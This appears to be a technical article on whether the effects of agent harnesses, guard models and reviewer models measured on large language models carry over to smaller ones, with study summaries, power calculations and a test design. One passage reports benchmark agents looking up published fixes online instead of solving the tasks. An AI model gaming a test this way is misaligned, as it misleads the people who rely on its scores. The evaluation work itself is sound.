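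The app also has to tell the user which problem occurred. Azish (2026) explains in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* that missing model files on Apple devices can produce the same error as an unsafe prompt. The request fails closed, but a user with an incomplete download may think an innocent question was flagged as dangerous. With separate messages, that user would know to wait for the download instead of rewording the question.

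Apple advises developers to explain a blocked request when the user is waiting for an answer, and to ignore the error when the app started the task on its own. It also recommends testing how the app handles safety errors. For a server guard, that test should include cutting the connection halfway through a task, since the agent may have changed some records but not others.

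## Why results from a very large model may not hold for a small one

A developer choosing a governance layer for a model that runs on a phone will often find that the layer's published test used a far larger model. That result is good evidence about the phone's model only if the two models fail in similar ways and respond similarly to the layer. Few teams have checked this for a governance layer on its own. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that replace a whole harness, which usually combines instructions, checks and limits with ordinary tools.

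### Two harnesses on ten models

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two harnesses for programming agents on five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. The simpler one, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The other, OpenCode, adds tools for searching and editing files and manages long conversations. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent repairs reported faults in existing software, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest.

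Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the mid-level ones most. It hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, and on V4-Pro it scored about the same as the simpler harness (34.3% against 33.7%, or about two tasks), so the benefit did not simply shrink as the models got stronger. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use a complex harness and a very strong one can do without it.

On more open-ended work, the trend reversed. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch, and on 70 of these tasks only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. In GitTaskBench, an agent uses existing code to solve 54 varied tasks, and OpenCode again helped only models above a certain level of ability. Hu and colleagues point out that repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, whereas open-ended tasks leave the planning to the model. They add that developers may have trained recent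 models on repair tasks in particular. If so, that training would partly explain OpenCode's shrinking lead on repairs.

Hu and colleagues ranked the models by a coding score rather than by size. Four of the five DeepSeek models have roughly 671 billion parameters, and none of the ten models would fit on a phone. Their results are therefore evidence about capability among large models.

Hu and colleagues also compare public leaderboard entries that use Claude models from 2025, which several newer generations have since replaced. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

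| Richer harness | Model | Score with mini-SWE-agent | Points gained | Net share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

The gain in points fell in every case. But the Tools harness fixed almost the same share of failures for both Sonnet models, so its gain fell between them mostly because there were fewer failures to fix.

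### Moving a harness to another model

Agents don't give the same results every time, so two harnesses may differ no more than two runs of the same harness. Liu and Han (2026) measured both differences in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses on 45 hard repair tasks. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%.

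Some pairings of model and harness showed real effects, but the direction depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

The Qwen deficit probably arose because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the limit on output length. A model that writes shorter responses wouldn't have had this problem. Of OpenCode's trials, 34 ended this way, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could still explain the increase (p = 0.076).

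In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of why a harness may not transfer. They built separate harnesses for models that repair security flaws. In each round, an optimizer model read the agent's failed and successful attempts and proposed changes to the agent's instructions and tools. The system kept only the changes that helped on other tasks. The table shows success on 200 real flaws for three models, all with Claude Opus 5.5 as the optimizer.

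| Model | Basic harness | Its own harness | Points gained | Gain relative to starting score | Net share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.8% | 40.8% | 36.1 | 750% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.5% | 77.7% | 32.2 | 71% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 59.5% | 91.8% | 32.2 | 54% | 80% |

The models gained nearly the same number of points. The smallest model had by far the largest relative gain but the lowest share of failures fixed. A claim that a layer "helps small models more" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

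The two Gemma models needed almost opposite remedies. With the basic harness, the 31B model got stuck repeating a command in 37% of its runs. Its new harness interrupts it after three repeats. The smaller E4B model stopped early, after a median of 16 steps, usually with a wrong repair or none. Its new harness instructs it not to finish until a tool reports that the flaw is gone. E4B's new harness also interrupts repeated commands, but removing this feature made no measurable difference.

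Lbath and colleagues then moved harnesses between models. The harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B did not improve that model, which already solved 87.5% of the tasks. The same harness raised Gemma 4 31B's score by 24.5 points and lowered gpt-oss-120B's by 12.2. Someone who tested it only on Muse-Glimmer would have discarded a harness that greatly helps a weaker model, and testing it only on Gemma would have led them to expect a gain for gpt-oss.

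Lbath and colleagues conclude that each model gains most from its own harness, since Gemma gained 32.2 points from its own and less from a transferred one. But Claude optimized Gemma's harness, while Muse-Glimmer optimized the transferred one. When Muse-Glimmer built a harness for Gemma, the gain was 26.7 points, only about 2 more than from the transferred harness. Most of the gap may therefore exist because Claude builds better harnesses. Lbath and colleagues describe no transfer from the 31B Gemma to E4B, which would have been the most useful for predicting results on a small device.

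Other groups report more successful transfers.

- *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimized a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and then used it with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose success rate rose from 30.0% to 35.6% over three runs. Harnesses from two rival methods, also optimized with Opus, added only 1.4 and 0.2 points.
- *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed a harness on GPT-5.4 that raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%.
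- *MemoHarness* (2026) found gains on all six models it moved a harness to, from 3.8 points on GPT-4.1 to 23.3 on GLM-5, but cautions that the pattern needs confirming on more models and tasks.
- *HarnessNet* (2026) moved a harness from a 9-billion-parameter model to two others of similar size, one of them from a different family, and both improved.
- *ExpHarness* (2026) moved one from a large model to a small one. It remained below a harness trained for the small model.

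Each of these papers introduces its own method, so they may be more likely to report transfers that worked. Even so, their results are good evidence that harnesses sometimes transfer. Large and small models share some failures, such as editing the wrong file, and a fix for one of these can help both.

Fine-tuning may make it harder to move a model to a different harness. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another harness, while models without that training varied far less. A business that trains a small model on records of its agent's work may therefore make the model dependent on the current harness.

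### Compliance in a simulated bank

These experiments mostly measured whether the agent finished its work. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured whether the agent followed rules. Four open models acted as assistants in a simulated bank with a 1,746-word manual on matters such as refunds, identity checks and suspicious transfers. Each model faced the same 156 cases in each of five harnesses. A program scored the actions the assistant took, and counted forbidden actions separately from refusals to do something permitted. For three of the harnesses, the table shows the share of cases with neither error.

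| Model | Manual in the prompt | Manual available only by search | Manual in the prompt, plus a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.6% | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.7% | 82.1% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 92.3% |

The reviewer is a second copy of the same model that can block an action or message before it takes effect. Overall, it cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals. The model that did worst without the reviewer gained 8.3 points and the one that did best gained nothing, as expected given how much room each had to improve. The two in the middle started only about a point apart, but one gained three times as much as the other.

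The gap between the best and worst of the five harnesses was 11.5 points for the Qwen model and 1.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The Qwen model ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. Huyut tested directly whether the harness effect differs between models, using an interaction test, and calls the result (p = 0.07) suggestive. When the models were tested one at a time, two showed a clear harness effect and two didn't, but separate tests can't establish that the effect differs between models. The 156 cases are 39 basic situations, each in two wordings and with or without pressure on the assistant, so they carry less information than 156 unrelated cases would.

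A much larger experiment shows that such interactions exist. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored responses from six leading models, asked directly or through one of three scaffolds, on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. One scaffold had a second copy of the model criticise each answer, which could then be revised. On average, this scaffold lowered the safety score by only 0.8 points, but it raised Llama 4's score by 3.8 points and lowered those of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9.

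The effects of the scaffold that split each question into parts varied even more between models. On the same questions about resisting a user's opinion, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An average across models would have hidden both changes. All six models tested are large, so Gringras's results show that effects vary between models, but not that they vary with size.

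### A strong model that builds for a weaker one

A large model can help a smaller one by writing its harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, strong models built harnesses to help GPT-5.4-mini answer 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The builders could see the answers to only 195 of them. Without a harness, the small model averaged 48.8%. All 57 harnesses raised that score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% at best. The best one corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 right answers wrong.

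This transfers skill from one model to another, which is different from applying a test result from one model size to another. The builders tried each harness on GPT-5.4-mini itself and revised it in response to that model's mistakes. Much of the gain also came from moving work out of the model. Harnesses in which ordinary code answered more of the questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one, code answered essentially all the questions with 87.9% accuracy, so the size of the governed model no longer mattered for those questions.

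In the earlier comparison, the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less than half as many points as GPT-5.4-mini, but the gains were similar as a share of each model's failures. Harnesses from five builders removed a net 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on average and 46% of Gemini's. The models differed more in how often a harness lowered their scores. Across 20 combinations of builder and test, no harness lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score, but 9 lowered Gemini's, mostly on tests where it already did well.

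### How many tasks a size effect needs

Showing that a layer works differently on two models takes far more data than showing that it works on one. Suppose the estimated effect on each model has a standard error *e*, the typical size of its chance error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the effects is

**√(e² + e²) = √2 · e ≈ 1.41e**

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 1.41*e* to *e* takes twice as many tasks on each model, or four times as many in total as a study of one model. If the difference in effect between the models is only half as large as the effect itself, each model needs eight times as many tasks as a study of one model would.

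In Liu and Han's data, two harnesses on the same model typically had different pass/fail outcomes on about 14% of tasks, which makes the standard error of the difference in pass rate about √(0.14/*n*) for *n* tasks. A true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected four times in five at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| What the study should detect | Tasks per model |
|---|---|
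| A 5-point effect on one model | about 440 |
| A 5-point difference between the effects on two models | about 880 |
| A 2.5-point difference between the effects on two models | about 3,500 |

Liu and Han's more exact calculation agrees with the first row. It also shows that, with 45 tasks and this rate of disagreement, no difference of any size can be detected that reliably.

The same arithmetic applies to the Qwen trend in Hu and colleagues' results. With 300 tasks and 14% disagreement, OpenCode's lead on each model has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The lead fell from 6 to 2.67 points, a drop of 3.3 with a standard error of about 3.1. The 95% interval for that drop runs from roughly −3 to 9, so the lead may not have shrunk at all. The lead also narrowed across the models in between, which adds some support for the trend, but Hu and colleagues ran each combination only once. They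 turned off random sampling to reduce variation, though Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which pass rates still varied between runs after that step.

Using the same tasks for both models can reduce the number needed. If the layer tends to help both models on the same tasks, the chance errors in the two effects partly cancel. The standard error of the difference is then √(2(1 − ρ)) · *e*, where ρ is the correlation between the errors and *e* is the standard error of each model's effect. At ρ = 0.5, estimating the difference takes no more tasks per model than estimating a single effect with the same precision. Repeating each task also helps, but it reduces only the error from run-to-run variation, since a hundred repeats of 25 tasks still cover only 25 situations.

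### What can look like a size effect

Pass/fail scoring can make a layer's effectiveness appear to change with model size when it does not. In a hypothetical example, a task has ten steps that must all be right, and the layer fixes a quarter of the faulty steps at every model size.

| Model | Steps right, without and with layer | Tasks passed, without and with layer | Points gained | Share of failed tasks fixed |
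|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% → 62.5% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.8 | 1% |
| Middling | 90% → 92.5% | 34.9% → 45.9% | 11.0 | 17% |
| Strong | 99% → 99.25% | 90.4% → 92.7% | 2.3 | 24% |

The layer works equally well on every model's steps, but judging by pass rates, it appears to do nothing for the weak model and to help the middling one most. Johnson and Naimi's spare-capacity account predicts a similar lack of improvement for weak models, so pass rates alone can't support that account. The share of failed tasks that the layer fixes is also misleading, because it makes the layer seem more effective on stronger models. Only a score for individual steps would show that the layer works equally well on all of them.

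The weak model's result is a floor effect, since nearly every task fails whatever the layer does. Muse-Glimmer's 87.5% is the opposite, a ceiling effect. Huyut's first pilot also had a ceiling effect, with 97% to 100% of cases correct in every harness, so he made the cases harder before the main experiment. Even then, 7 of the 11 rule groups stayed near the ceiling in most harnesses, which made differences between models harder to detect.

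Correlations between headroom and gain need similar care. *AI4AI at Test-Time* reports a correlation of 0.75 and calls the pattern a "headroom law". Headroom is 100% minus the starting score, and gain is the final score minus the starting score, so a lower starting score raises both. If final scores were unrelated to starting scores and varied just as much, the correlation would still be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

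Changes in the test itself can also affect models differently. In Gringras's experiment, the scaffold that split up questions usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing the parts on. In a separate test, Gringras found that asking the same safety questions with or without options shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points. So some of the apparent change in safety probably came from the change in format.

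Liu and Han found another source of error. In early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published repair in 312 of 439 trials, while agents using Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut off access. Otherwise, a comparison between the two groups of models would have partly measured how often each group looked up the answer.

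### Designing a test across sizes

No published experiment described here changes only the model's size while keeping the governance layer fixed and running enough tasks to measure the difference.

1. **Choose at least four sizes from one family and generation**, with the same numerical precision and the same setting for written reasoning. Two extra sizes in the middle barely improve the estimate of a straight trend (its standard error falls from 1.41*e* to 1.34*e*), but they can reveal a peak like the one in the DeepSeek results.
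2. **Pilot the tasks without the layer.** The smallest model should pass some of them and the largest should fail some. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails reveal little about size.
3. **Fix the layer, the scoring and the main comparison in advance.** A change of threshold was enough to reverse the rankings of guard models, so nobody should choose one after seeing the results. The team should also state how small a difference would count as none. Gringras, for example, set that margin at 2 points.
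4. **Run every model on the same tasks with and without the layer, at least twice each.** The repeats show how much results change when nothing else does. With 880 tasks, four sizes and two runs in each condition, this comes to 14,080 runs.
5. **Count corrected and spoiled outputs separately.** Net gains can hide a good deal of damage. In Lbath and colleagues' tests on Gemma 4 31B, a rival method called ContraFix solved 39 tasks that the basic harness didn't but failed 34 that it had solved.
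6. **Report points gained, the share of failures fixed and a score for partial success.** As in Yuan's rewriting loop, the first can fall with size while the second stays roughly level.
7. **Measure the cost on each model.** In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.
8. **Repeat the test in a second family.** Otherwise a quirk of one developer's training may look like an effect of size.

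A team that can adjust the layer should also test a version adjusted for each model size. *MoHA* (2026), a study of agents that analyse long videos, has a useful design for this. It runs each model with the harness adjusted for it and with those adjusted for the other models. If every model does best with its own harness, the best harness depends on the model, but if the same one works best for every model, it is probably just better overall.

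### What carries over to a smaller model

A result is more likely to carry over if it doesn't depend on what the governed model does next.

| Result on a large model | What it implies for a small one |
|---|---|
| A correct gate blocks a listed action | It should block it again. Retest whether the model can still finish the task. |
| Constrained decoding always gives a valid format | It will do so again. Retest whether the content is right. |
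| A guard catches 80% of a fixed set of harmful prompts | It will catch the same prompts. Retest how many harmful answers that prevents. |
| A guard adds 5% to the compute | Recalculate this for the smaller model. |
| A written procedure or rewriting loop adds 10 points | Retest this, because the small model has to apply the rules or make the repairs itself. |
| A reviewer made from the same model reduces violations | Retest this, because both the assistant and its reviewer get weaker. |
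| A layer has no effect on a model that rarely fails | This says almost nothing about a model that fails often. |

A guard that reads answers is less predictable than one that reads prompts, since a small model writes different answers.

Some failures persist across models and layers. In Huyut's bank, all four models had trouble with rules that depend on counting days, such as a 14-day limit on withdrawing from a loan, and none of the five harnesses solved the problem. The reviewer didn't help with that limit at all, probably because it made the same mistake as the assistant. Code that calculates the date would probably work better at any of these sizes, although someone should still check that the model gives it the right dates.

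A developer with one small model can avoid most of this uncertainty. The developer can first run the model without a layer and read its failures to see, for example, whether it quits early like E4B or gets stuck like the 31B Gemma, then choose a layer that addresses those failures and test it on the same model. This test doesn't have to measure a size effect, so about 440 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point gain, and far fewer would be enough for a gain as large as those in Lbath and colleagues' table.
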